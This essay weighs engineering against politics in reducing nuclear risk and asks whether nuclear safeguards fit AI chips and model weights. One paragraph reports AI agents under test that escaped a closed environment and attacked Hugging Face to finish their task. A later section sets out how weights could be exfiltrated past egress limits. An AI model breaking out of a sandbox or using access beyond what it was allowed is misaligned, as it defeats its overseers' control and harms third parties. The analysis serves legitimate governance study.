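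Pakistan's case shows that withholding nuclear weapon locks from a state does not guarantee that it will be cautious. Pakistan says it developed its own coded controls, and in 2011 it tested the Nasr, a short-range missile that would have to move close to the front in a war with India. It developed the Nasr mainly because India had a stronger conventional army.

Equipment for dismantling weapons seems to carry little danger of this kind. Unlike a lock, which makes an assembled weapon safer to deploy, a container for plutonium from a dismantled warhead does not make deployment easier. German Smirnov, a Russian warhead engineer, said the containers and vehicles his country received had sped up the destruction of surplus weapons.

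### When safety technology spreads

The technologies that rivals shared were ones that each side wanted the other to have and that could be shared without exposing secrets.

| Technology | Did each side want the other to have it? | Could it be shared without exposing secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of a coded lock | Yes | Yes | Shared with the Soviet Union |
| Containers and emergency equipment | Yes | Yes | Shared with Russia |
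| Solvent for stuck explosive | Yes | Yes | Shared with Russia |
| High-speed computers | No | Partly | Withheld from Russia |
| Detailed design of a modern lock | Disputed | No | Withheld from China and Pakistan |

Engineers can sometimes make a technology safe to share without revealing secrets, as they did when they filtered the signal in 1988. They can also protect a warhead from the outside, which requires less knowledge of its design. Neither approach helps if one government does not want the other to be safer, or if it worries more about a domestic scandal than about an accident in the other country.

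Wanting the same result may also not be enough if one country always pays. Lev Ryabev, a senior Russian atomic energy official, thought that both sides had to benefit or suspicion would follow. Russia Matters argues that by the 2010s Russia's improved security called for a partnership of equals instead of a donor and a recipient, but the cooperation largely ended.

The personal relationships are disappearing too. Two American participants warn in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* that no new generation of experts is learning to discuss these subjects with the other side. Official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security has stopped, according to NTI. In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from both countries together near Beijing to continue unofficial talks.

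RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to artificial intelligence. It recommends early contact between experts, but warns that technical help could also improve China's AI capabilities. It therefore suggests that risk management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects. These would be easier to share than a technical safeguard, but they would protect people only if the companies and agencies receiving them changed their practices.

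## How much of the reduction in risk came from engineering

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of nuclear war, so nobody can say exactly how much engineers reduced it. Researchers can count accidents, false alarms, nuclear tests and warheads, and compare cases in which instruments, political will or both were available. The comparison suggests that engineers did most to prevent accidents and unauthorized use. They also helped make a few treaties possible, but had little to do with the largest cuts in warheads.

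### What researchers can count

The clearest decline is in testing. For three decades after the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, six countries together conducted about one underground test a week. Since 1998 North Korea has been the only country to test openly, and its last test was in 2017.

The American arsenal peaked around 1966 and the Soviet arsenal around 1985, according to a chart that von Hippel and colleagues reproduce. Most estimates put the world total at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. In 2026 the Swedish institute SIPRI estimated it at 12,187, more than 80 percent lower, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*.

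The total number of warheads has almost stopped falling. It dropped by only 54 in the year to January 2026, mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled retired weapons, while the number of deployed warheads rose from 3,912 to 4,012 (The Korea Herald, *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*). Von Hippel and colleagues think the world stockpile has probably grown by a few hundred in three years because of China. This is compatible with the drop in SIPRI's total, which includes about 2,400 warheads outside the usable stockpiles. Warhead totals are a better guide to how destructive a war could be than to how likely it is, and SIPRI's director told AFP that nuclear dangers were rising even though there were fewer weapons.

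Accidents and false alarms are harder to interpret. The Defense Department's list of 32 accidents with American weapons stops in 1980. A rise in the number of possible missile threats that duty officers assess could mean that the sensors had become less reliable or more sensitive.

### Estimates of the chance of war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but this record rules out only a high risk. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 3.6 percent throughout, the world would have had a 5 percent chance of avoiding one for that long. At 1 percent a year the chance would have been 44 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would have been 92 percent. Cutting the yearly risk tenfold, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, would therefore only have about doubled the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years.

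Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war by breaking it into parts. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Stanford engineer Martin Hellman multiplied the rate of dangerous events by the chances that such an event leads to a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, that the crisis leads to nuclear use, and that nuclear use leads to full-scale war. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) modeled only wars that begin with a false alarm. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute instead collected forecasts. The median expert gave a 5 percent chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 1 percent.

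| Source | Event | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like that of 1962 | 0.02 to 0.5 percent |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | War after the United States or Russia misreads a false alarm | Below 0.1 to about 7 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Conflict that kills more than 10 million people | 0.24 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, skilled forecasters | The same | 0.05 percent |

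These estimates rest largely on judgment. Hellman's highest figure is 25 times his lowest, so his range is too wide to show the effect of a safety device that cut the total risk by a tenth.

Estimates of accident risk are older. The early study that put the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion at one in five per decade implies a risk of about 2 percent a year. That is higher than most of the figures above for war, though a single accidental explosion would do far less harm than a war unless it started one.

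### A simple model

Suppose accidents made up 10 percent of the total risk, with each outcome weighted by its likelihood and harm. If engineers removed 90 percent of the accident risk, the total would fall by 9 percent (0.10 × 0.90). Accidents would then make up only about 1 percent of the remaining risk, so even a perfect new safety device could remove only that 1 percent.

New weapons can cancel such a gain. If deliberate attack and escalation made up 60 percent of the original risk, weapons that raised that part by 15 percent would add back 9 percentage points.

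Governments create part of this larger risk on purpose. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear program at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, explains in Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* that deterrence works only if it frightens the adversary. Deterrence therefore puts leaders under stress by design, even when warheads are made safer.

The model also assumes that each cause has its own share of the credit, which is often false. Suppose a treaty needed both a new instrument and a willing leader. If either had been missing, there would have been no treaty, so the same argument gives all the credit to each. For agreements, it is more useful to look for the binding constraint, the missing element that would change the outcome if supplied, because the others are already in place.

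### The test ban that waited for politics

Richards and Zavales write that a general belief in the weakness of seismology did much to prevent a complete test ban by 1963, although the American, Soviet and British leaders apparently favored one.

In April 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions of 1 or 2 kilotons. It also concluded that a test ban would carry small risks and large political advantages, although it had no diplomats or political scientists among its members. Critics attacked the panel for this and for not considering deliberate cheating. Richards and Zavales see the mixing of technical and political judgments as a lasting problem in the debate, because experts can estimate what a network will detect but not how much undetected testing a country should accept.

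Soviet and American officials also understood the purpose of the Geneva talks differently. The Soviets saw the experts' meeting as a formality before an inevitable treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher has made a similar argument about nuclear verification in general, that measurements limit the range of reasonable opinion but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

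By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, so the main obstacle was political. President Carter set the 150-kiloton treaty aside to pursue a complete ban, and his successors opposed further limits. The Senate twice failed to finish ratifying the 150-kiloton treaty. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States set off about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278, according to van der Vink and Paine.

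The 150-kiloton limit did little to hinder the weapons laboratories. It took effect almost two years after the signing, and the United States used the interval to test warheads with two to seven times the permitted yield. Livermore's director later testified that these tests had provided the data for the MX and Trident II warheads and the B83 bomb.

Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether a ban was verifiable also opposed one. This explanation fits the history after 1970 better than the earlier history, and they acknowledge that technical limits had once been a serious constraint.

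Soviet testing ended largely because of protests that had nothing to do with better seismometers. In February 1989, two underground tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive material, and about 5,000 people gathered in Alma-Ata on two days' notice. A leader of the protest movement won a seat in the Soviet parliament, and Kazakhstan closed the test site in August 1991.

### Limits without inspection

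Governments have also accepted limits that nobody could fully verify. In 1958 Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet tests, and Eisenhower joined him after both countries had rushed through another series. The moratorium had no inspection system and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

Public anger over fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 spread radioactive dust over a Japanese fishing boat and an inhabited atoll. Researchers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth and found easily measurable radioactive strontium in them. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered signatures from 11,000 scientists opposed to atmospheric testing (von Hippel describes both campaigns).

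Engineers also made the 1963 treaty easier to accept by learning to contain explosions underground. Gerald Johnson, who ran Livermore's test program, recalled waiting up to three weeks for winds that would carry fallout in an acceptable direction, and underground testing ended those delays. The drawback was that the United States and the Soviet Union could sign the ban and keep developing weapons. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty does not appear to have constrained the superpowers' weapons programs. It did spare people further fallout from American, Soviet and British tests.

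The largest quick reduction came from two announcements. On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush said the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its long-range bombers off alert. Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later. Neither leader waited for a treaty or provided for inspections.

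Declassified figures show that the American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 13,700 in 1992. Not all of that fall came from Bush's announcement, but it was faster than any treaty had achieved. The withdrawals removed some of the weapons that had worried safety engineers most, such as nuclear artillery shells, and required no new devices. But nobody could confirm what the Soviet Union and later Russia did. American officials have since accused Russia of breaking some of its promises, and outside estimates of its short-range arsenal remain uncertain.

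Treaties don't explain most of the fall in the world's total either. The American stockpile began to shrink in the late 1960s, before any treaty limited launchers, and no treaty has limited a country's total number of warheads. Engineers helped make the later cuts harder to reverse. Russia diluted uranium from about 20,000 warheads for use in power plants, a number equal to roughly a third of the fall in the world total since 1986. That work began only after governments had decided they had more warheads than they needed.

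### Agreements that needed an instrument

SALT I is the strongest case that an arms control treaty needed a particular technology. The Soviet Union rejected inspectors, so the United States would have had no reliable way to count Soviet silos without satellites. Satellites were probably necessary for the treaty but probably not sufficient, because American satellites had been photographing Soviet launch sites for more than a decade before it was signed.

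The INF Treaty needed more specialized instruments to tell the banned SS-20 from the legal SS-25. Inspectors used neutron readings in addition to the X-ray scanner at the factory gate, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). Without such tests, the United States would have had to trust Soviet labels, or the Soviet Union would have had to open its legal missiles. Inspection also required Soviet leaders to overrule their generals' objections.

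The 150-kiloton treaty is a weaker example. The Senate approved it in 1990, after the two countries had measured each other's explosions on site. But seismologists could already measure Soviet yields well enough, and the limit had applied in practice since 1976.

| Agreement or decision | Were the instruments ready? | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Complete test ban, 1963 | Not clearly | Both instruments and politics |
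| Complete test ban, 1970s and 1980s | Yes | Politics |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes, since the 1960s | Probably politics, once satellites existed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Only after special development | Both |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Nobody required any | Politics |
| Approval of the 150-kiloton treaty, 1990 | Yes | Politics, although on-site measurement helped |

### Engineering that made war more likely

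Engineers also designed the weapons, and some of their improvements gave both sides more reason to strike first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles, more than it has. With ten, it would need only 20 and keep 80 in reserve.

Accuracy has an even stronger effect. A standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

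*p* = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²)

Here *r* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and *c* is the distance within which half of all warheads land. If *r* and *c* are equal, *p* is 50 percent, and about 25 of every 100 silos survive an attack with two warheads each. If engineers halve *c*, *p* rises to 94 percent and fewer than one silo in 100 survives. Achieving the same result with a larger bomb would take eight times the yield, because *r* grows only with the cube root of yield.

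Both trends came together in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration backed new missiles accurate enough to destroy a large part of the Soviet long-range force. A country that fears losing its silos has more reason to launch on warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. Better accuracy also made the 150-kiloton limit less restrictive, since a more accurate missile needs less explosive yield to destroy its target.

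Some military engineering, however, made surprise attack less attractive. Missile submarines are hard to find, so even an accurate strike on every silo would leave the victim able to retaliate. Submarines probably did more to prevent deliberate war than any safety device, although nobody designed them for that purpose and they could also launch missiles at short range.

Engineers could reduce nuclear risk by arguing against a weapon, as missile defense shows. In 1983 Reagan announced a plan for defenses in space, which critics called Star Wars. Soviet scientists advised their government not to copy it and to develop much cheaper countermeasures instead. A Pentagon publication later claimed that a site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, was part of a secret Soviet equivalent. American visitors found only low-powered lasers there, and the operators said they had never even detected a reflection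 from a satellite fitted with a special mirror.

For an earlier system in the late 1960s, the Pentagon planned to put interceptors in the suburbs of American cities, with nuclear warheads 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Residents feared an accidental explosion, and their protests drew Congress's attention to the scientists' criticisms. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only because the vice president broke a tie, and the Nixon administration decided to bargain the system away in what became the 1972 treaty.

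### Was engineering marginal, essential or a last defense?

Those who consider engineering marginal can point to the timing of agreements. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Sensors and computers improved over those years, so a lack of instruments cannot explain the change. Panda, who has long experience in nuclear policy, and James McKeon reach a similar conclusion in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). They grant that technology limited verification at times, but write that the "primary obstacles to robust verification have been political," both within countries and between them.

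Their claim covers verification but not safety devices. They also distinguish inspecting a country's civilian nuclear industry from the checks two rivals make on each other's weapons. Politics has hampered both, but civilian inspections depend much more on routine measurement, which the IAEA could not do without its instruments.

The opposite view is common among people who want AI treaties. According to Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties*, nuclear limits came about "largely because of technology," since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. The forum post *If you can't trust, then verify* gives a better example, in which American inspectors X-rayed containers outside a Russian missile factory for about two decades.

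The factory case supports the claim that an instrument can replace some trust. The general claim is too strong, because the withdrawals of 1991 had no verification and nobody has ever verified a nuclear power's total number of warheads. The factory inspections also took place while relations were improving, and they did not save the INF Treaty. As Daley puts it, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. Panda and Chris LaRoche make a related criticism in their *Foreign Affairs* essay. In Minval Politika's Russian version, they warn that comparisons with AI credit the nuclear system with successes that are still in dispute.

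The third view is that engineers prevented disasters that diplomats had no way to address. Its best evidence comes from Palomares and Thule, where the high explosive in six bombs detonated without producing a nuclear yield. No treaty could have changed what happened inside those bombs. During the false alarm of June 1980, direct lines from the sensors let officers see within minutes that the attack was not real. Of the three views, this is the most convincing for accidents. But officials could also reduce the danger by flying armed bombers less often, and ending the airborne patrols removed much of it before the best safety devices existed.

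The views conflict less than they seem to, because each describes a different source of risk. The table adds them up, using guesses for the shares and effects, chosen to show the range. A negative number means engineering increased the risk.

| Source of risk | Share of original risk | Removed by engineering, low guess | Removed by engineering, high guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental explosion | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
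| Unauthorized use | 10 percent | 30 percent | 80 percent |
| Response to a false alarm | 20 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Deliberate war or escalation | 60 percent | −10 percent | 10 percent |
| **Total** | **100 percent** | **4 percent** | **33 percent** |

Most of the gap between 4 and 33 percent comes from the bottom two sources, for which the evidence is weakest. By comparison, if the end of the Cold War halved the risk of deliberate war, that alone would have reduced total risk by 30 percent. Under most plausible guesses, politics reduced the risk more than engineering did, although the margin is uncertain. Political gains are also easier to lose. A strong link still protects a warhead when relations collapse, whereas New START's inspections stopped in 2020 and its limits lapsed when the treaty expired in 2026.

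### Preparing instruments before governments want them

Panda and McKeon advise preparing the technical work now, even if politics is usually the binding constraint and a political opportunity seems unlikely. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2025), a disarmament institute at Uppsala University, gives the same advice because a change of leader or a near miss can create an opening that closes within months, and developing a verification tool takes longer.

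The INF Treaty supports this advice. Sandia began working on factory-gate monitoring after the talks collapsed in 1983, so when Gorbachev's government became willing to accept inspectors, negotiators had a system to propose. For the complete test ban, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 treaty later adopted. The monitoring network has operated since then, although the treaty is not in force. It has identified North Korea's tests and supplies tsunami warnings to 20 countries, including the United States and Russia, according to the Stimson Center.

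Early work can also be wasted. No treaty yet uses the information barrier developed in the 1990s or the graphite method for estimating past plutonium production. Funding such work is still reasonable, because a small research program costs little compared with the harm from a missed agreement. But the cases do not show that having an instrument ready makes governments more likely to negotiate. The monitoring network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests but did not prevent them.

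## Fissile material and copyable software

Nuclear safeguards work because inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and detect their radiation. A government that wanted similar control over artificial intelligence (AI) would first have to decide what to guard. It could guard the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, or the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

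AI is often compared with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons, according to Minval Politika's Russian version of Panda and LaRoche's *Foreign Affairs* essay. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when people ask him about regulation.

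In 2025 the American government nearly imposed controls on both chips and weights. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" covered sales of the most powerful chips to most countries and the storage of advanced weights, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the rule two days before it was to take effect, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation.

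### Six properties compared

Six properties of fissile material helped make safeguards work. Chips have some of them, and weights have almost none.

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Yes, because one company makes most of the best ones | Not after the first copy |
| Slow to make | Years to build the plants | Years to build a factory, months to make a chip | Weeks or months to train, minutes to copy |
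| Countable | By weight, with some error | One by one | No, because nobody can know how many copies exist |
| Detectable | By radiation | Large clusters, by their power use | No |
| Used up or recoverable | Reactors use it up, and police can seize it | Chips become obsolete, and police can seize them | Neither |
| Few civilian uses | Yes, at weapons grade | No | No |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come as whole items. A missing chip is a definite discrepancy, whereas a plant's plutonium accounts almost never balance exactly. Finding hidden chips is harder, especially in small numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, which is difficult to conceal. A thousand need 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

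Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so controls that deny it to a country do little harm to its economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022.

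Nuclear-armed states guard their warheads with soldiers and try never to lose possession of one. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that AI companies, by contrast, earn money by spreading their products as widely and quickly as they can. Most customers use a model through the company's own computers and never receive the weights, so a company can sell access and keep control of the model, but only if the weights stay secret.

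### Copying a terabyte

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if each one is stored in one byte. A line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can send those 8 trillion bits in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold the file.

A company can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold its model weights. This slows copying but does not make it impossible.

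| Speed of the outgoing line | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

In 93 days, security staff have a reasonable chance of noticing the theft and stopping it. But a company also has to send answers to its customers, and a thief can hide the weights in that traffic. If a data center sends out 10 billion words a day, or roughly 60 gigabytes, a thief who uses 1 percent of that traffic needs about four and a half years. At a trillion words a day, the thief needs 17 days. A limit therefore works best where the weights are kept apart from the busiest services, though a company with many customers needs copies in many places.

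A thief can also get around the limit by storing each parameter in half a byte, which halves the file and usually reduces the model's quality only somewhat. An employee can carry the model out on a drive, and an intruder who controls the equipment that enforces the limit can switch the limit off. Someone who wants the company's training methods rather than the model needs only a few documents and some code, which are small enough to pass through almost any limit.

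Stealing uranium reduces a plant's stock, though the loss may be too small to show up in its accounts. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Police who recover stolen uranium can return it to guarded storage, and a plant can dilute it into reactor fuel. Seizing a drive that holds a stolen file does not remove any other copies, and police cannot know whether the thief made any.

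In this respect weights resemble nuclear secrets more than nuclear material. Vermeer (2024) observes in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a failure to protect nuclear secrets could not be reversed. But Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union only a design, and it took about four more years to produce the plutonium and build the bomb, whereas stolen weights are a finished product. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold the trillion-parameter model with a little room to spare. A thief would need thousands of chips to serve millions of people, but could use the model with one such server. A limited supply of chips would therefore restrict how widely he could use a stolen model but do little to stop him from using it.

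Unlike uranium, AI models can also act on their own. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment found a weakness that let them reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their assigned task. The agents were not stealing their own weights, but the case shows that companies have to guard against the model as well as thieves. War on the Rocks concludes that keeping custody of nuclear weapons looks much easier by comparison.

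### The argument that chips are the fissile material of AI

Since companies may not be able to keep weights secret for long, many people would rather control what it takes to produce them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, says American officials controlled chips because they expected more computing power to produce better models and AI to improve exponentially. A lead in chips would then become a growing lead in AI.

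Supply is also concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates their production, relying on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A few governments acting together could decide who gets the chips, much as states that export nuclear equipment try to control who gets it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a treaty modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty under which only countries with sufficient domestic regulation could have powerful chips.

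The argument holds only if building a dangerous model requires many advanced chips, governments can keep track of those chips, and a country without them has no other way to get an equivalent model. Developments in the field make each condition harder to meet.

### Better methods and another model's answers

The amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and has changed little since 1945, but the number of chips needed to train a given AI model falls as researchers find better training methods.

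Suppose that training a certain model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A company with 30,000 chips could then train the model in about 96 days. Suppose also that better methods cut the required operations by a factor of three each year. After three years, the same model would need 27 times fewer operations, and about 1,100 chips could train it in the same time. If an agency had set its "significant quantity" at 30,000 chips, that threshold would by then be about 27 times too high.

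Defenders of chip controls can answer that companies with more chips also benefit from better methods. If two developers both become three times as efficient, the one with ten times the chips still does ten times the work. The number of chips a developer has therefore remains a good measure of whether it can build the best model, but not of whether it can build a model above some fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, because the number of chips needed to reach that level keeps falling.

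The Chinese company DeepSeek shows both the strength and the weakness of this objection. In January 2025 it released R1, a model it had reportedly trained for less than $6 million, and Nvidia lost roughly $589 billion of its market value in one day. Investors seem to have feared that good AI no longer needed so many chips. But the $6 million covered only the final training run of R1's base model, not the earlier research and experiments.

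A developer can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. A billion words of answers take up about 6 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the weights in the example above. They would cost $15,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million words. Limits on outgoing data do not stop distillation, because the company sells the answers. By contrast, a country cannot enrich its uranium by studying another country's.

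Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "was almost certainly trained using Western model outputs," but they cite no evidence. According to a note at the end of their article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this claim. Even if they are right, distillation does not entirely replace chips, because the developer still has to train the copying model. That model can only copy what someone else has already built, so distillation helps followers stay close much more than it helps them take the lead.

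### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

Chips also get past controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling to China.

A small leak matters much less with chips than with fissile material. Someone who smuggles 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium may have enough for a bomb. With 1,000 smuggled chips, it would take about eight years to train the model in the example above, and by then the model would be long out of date. A government can therefore lose some chips and keep most of its lead, while losing enough uranium for one bomb can be a catastrophe. But smuggled chips become more useful as training methods improve. After three years of the assumed improvement, the same 1,000 chips could train that model in about three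 and a half months.

Customers can also rent chips without moving them. A Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services (cited in Dodge and Hochberg). An inspector who counted the chips in the data center would find none missing but would not learn who was using them. However, a cloud provider can refuse a suspicious customer, which is easier than searching for smuggled servers in another country.

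Training could also be spread over many smaller sites, which would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, sending one update over a 10-gigabit line takes 13 minutes, the same as copying the weights. If a run has 100,000 steps and the sites exchange updates after each, sending alone takes more than two and a half years. If each site works by itself for 100 steps between exchanges, sending takes about nine days. Researchers are developing methods that exchange updates less often, though these can reduce the quality of the trained model. Spreading out training does not reduce the total number of chips, so it does little to weaken controls on chip sales. It does weaken detection, because many small sites are harder to notice than one that uses as much power as a city.

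The concentration of suppliers may not last. AI Frontiers expects that Chinese companies could eventually reproduce the technology, since export controls give them a strong reason to try. Dodge and Hochberg, who want strict controls, cite estimates that put the half-life of the supply advantage at five to ten years, and they think ten is achievable if governments enforce the rules properly. The two sides largely agree that chip controls gain time, but disagree about how much that time matters. Enriched uranium, by contrast, has been a bottleneck for more than 80 years.

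### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their AI models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, change them and run them without the company's permission, and the company cannot take them back. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the leading models since 2023 have all been American, but in 2026 the best Chinese ones, such as Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, were only a few months behind. Minval Politika relays Epoch AI's figures from *Foreign Policy*.

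This lag is the strongest evidence against the idea that a country without the best chips cannot get an equivalent model. It does not show that the chip controls had no effect, since nobody knows how short the lag would have been without them. But it limits what secrecy can achieve. If an American company guards its weights perfectly and an open-weight model matches its performance a few months later, secrecy has delayed others' access to that level of capability by only those few months.

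When a state diverts nuclear material, other governments may have weeks or months to react before it has a weapon. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model gives them no such time, because anyone can then download the finished product.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old, and gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the danger, but a delay may be enough to repair many software flaws. It would help much less against a threat such as a new disease, where the defense takes years to build.

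Whether the lag persists depends partly on Beijing. An opinion article in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad compares the American approach to advanced models with the handling of nuclear weapons, and the Chinese approach with the export of nuclear energy, which countries share to win friends and customers. Trailing companies have good reason to give their models away, since this undercuts the leaders' profits. The article suggests that China might begin to guard its best models if they overtook the American ones.

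### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

AI Frontiers argues most directly against the non-proliferation model. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get, and says AI has no such input. It also argues that nuclear weapons have a binary value, since even a crude one transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. It recommends working through bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for products in wide use.

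The point about inputs holds for weights but only partly for chips, which suppliers can still withhold from many buyers. The point about value also implies, though AI Frontiers does not spell this out, that a lead in AI has to be defended again with every generation of chips and models, whereas denying a state uranium can keep it from building a bomb for decades.

The claim that AI is "not a weapon at all" has become harder to defend since June 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, about four of which it penetrated. Most uses of AI remain commercial, but the same model can be used for both programming and espionage.

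Vermeer takes a middle position. He compared AI with four earlier technologies and asked when the way governments handled each would suit AI.

| Technology | High barriers to competing? | Physical things to control? | Kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Very dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, with physical assets that governments can monitor |
| The internet | Falling over time | Yes | Low-risk |
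| Encryption products | No | No | Vermeer advises caution with this model |
| Genetic engineering | No | Yes | Accessible but possibly very dangerous |

Encryption is the most relevant warning for efforts to control model weights. The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption software, but it failed to stop the spread of open-source programs, and free-speech protections cast doubt on its legal authority to restrict them. Vermeer therefore advises officials to be wary of any policy that relies heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

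Genetic engineering shows that shared norms can work, at least for a while, even when there is no scarce material to control. In the 1970s scientists paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). University and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in 1975. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, even though this broke Chinese regulations and other researchers knew about it. The pause depended on a small community that agreed about the risks, and Vermeer sees no such agreement about AI.

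His comparison suggests that an AI model can move from one row of the table to another. While a company is training a leading model, it needs a lot of money and many chips in a known place, so the nuclear comparison fits fairly well. Once the company or a thief publishes the weights, the model is much more like encryption software.

Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for AI altogether but strongly support controls on chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. These views are compatible, even though denying chips to a rival also requires keeping track of them, because a seller can enforce an export ban at its own factories and sales offices, while a treaty requires inspectors inside the other country. Their argument that no treaty could work is weaker. They say that China would cheat, but Soviet leaders also had reasons to cheat on missile limits, and inspectors still counted Soviet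 missiles for years.

According to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on Panda and LaRoche's essay, the two object to the analogy partly because governments can track and count the materials for a bomb, while people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. The essay also shows that inspection alone accounts for little of the nuclear record. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programs under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons anyway.

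This history weakens the case for copying the nuclear system, but it also suggests that AI controls can be useful without being airtight. Nuclear controls leaked, yet they still made bombs hard enough to build that other pressures could limit proliferation. Chip controls could help in the same way, provided governments don't expect them to do more than cause delay.

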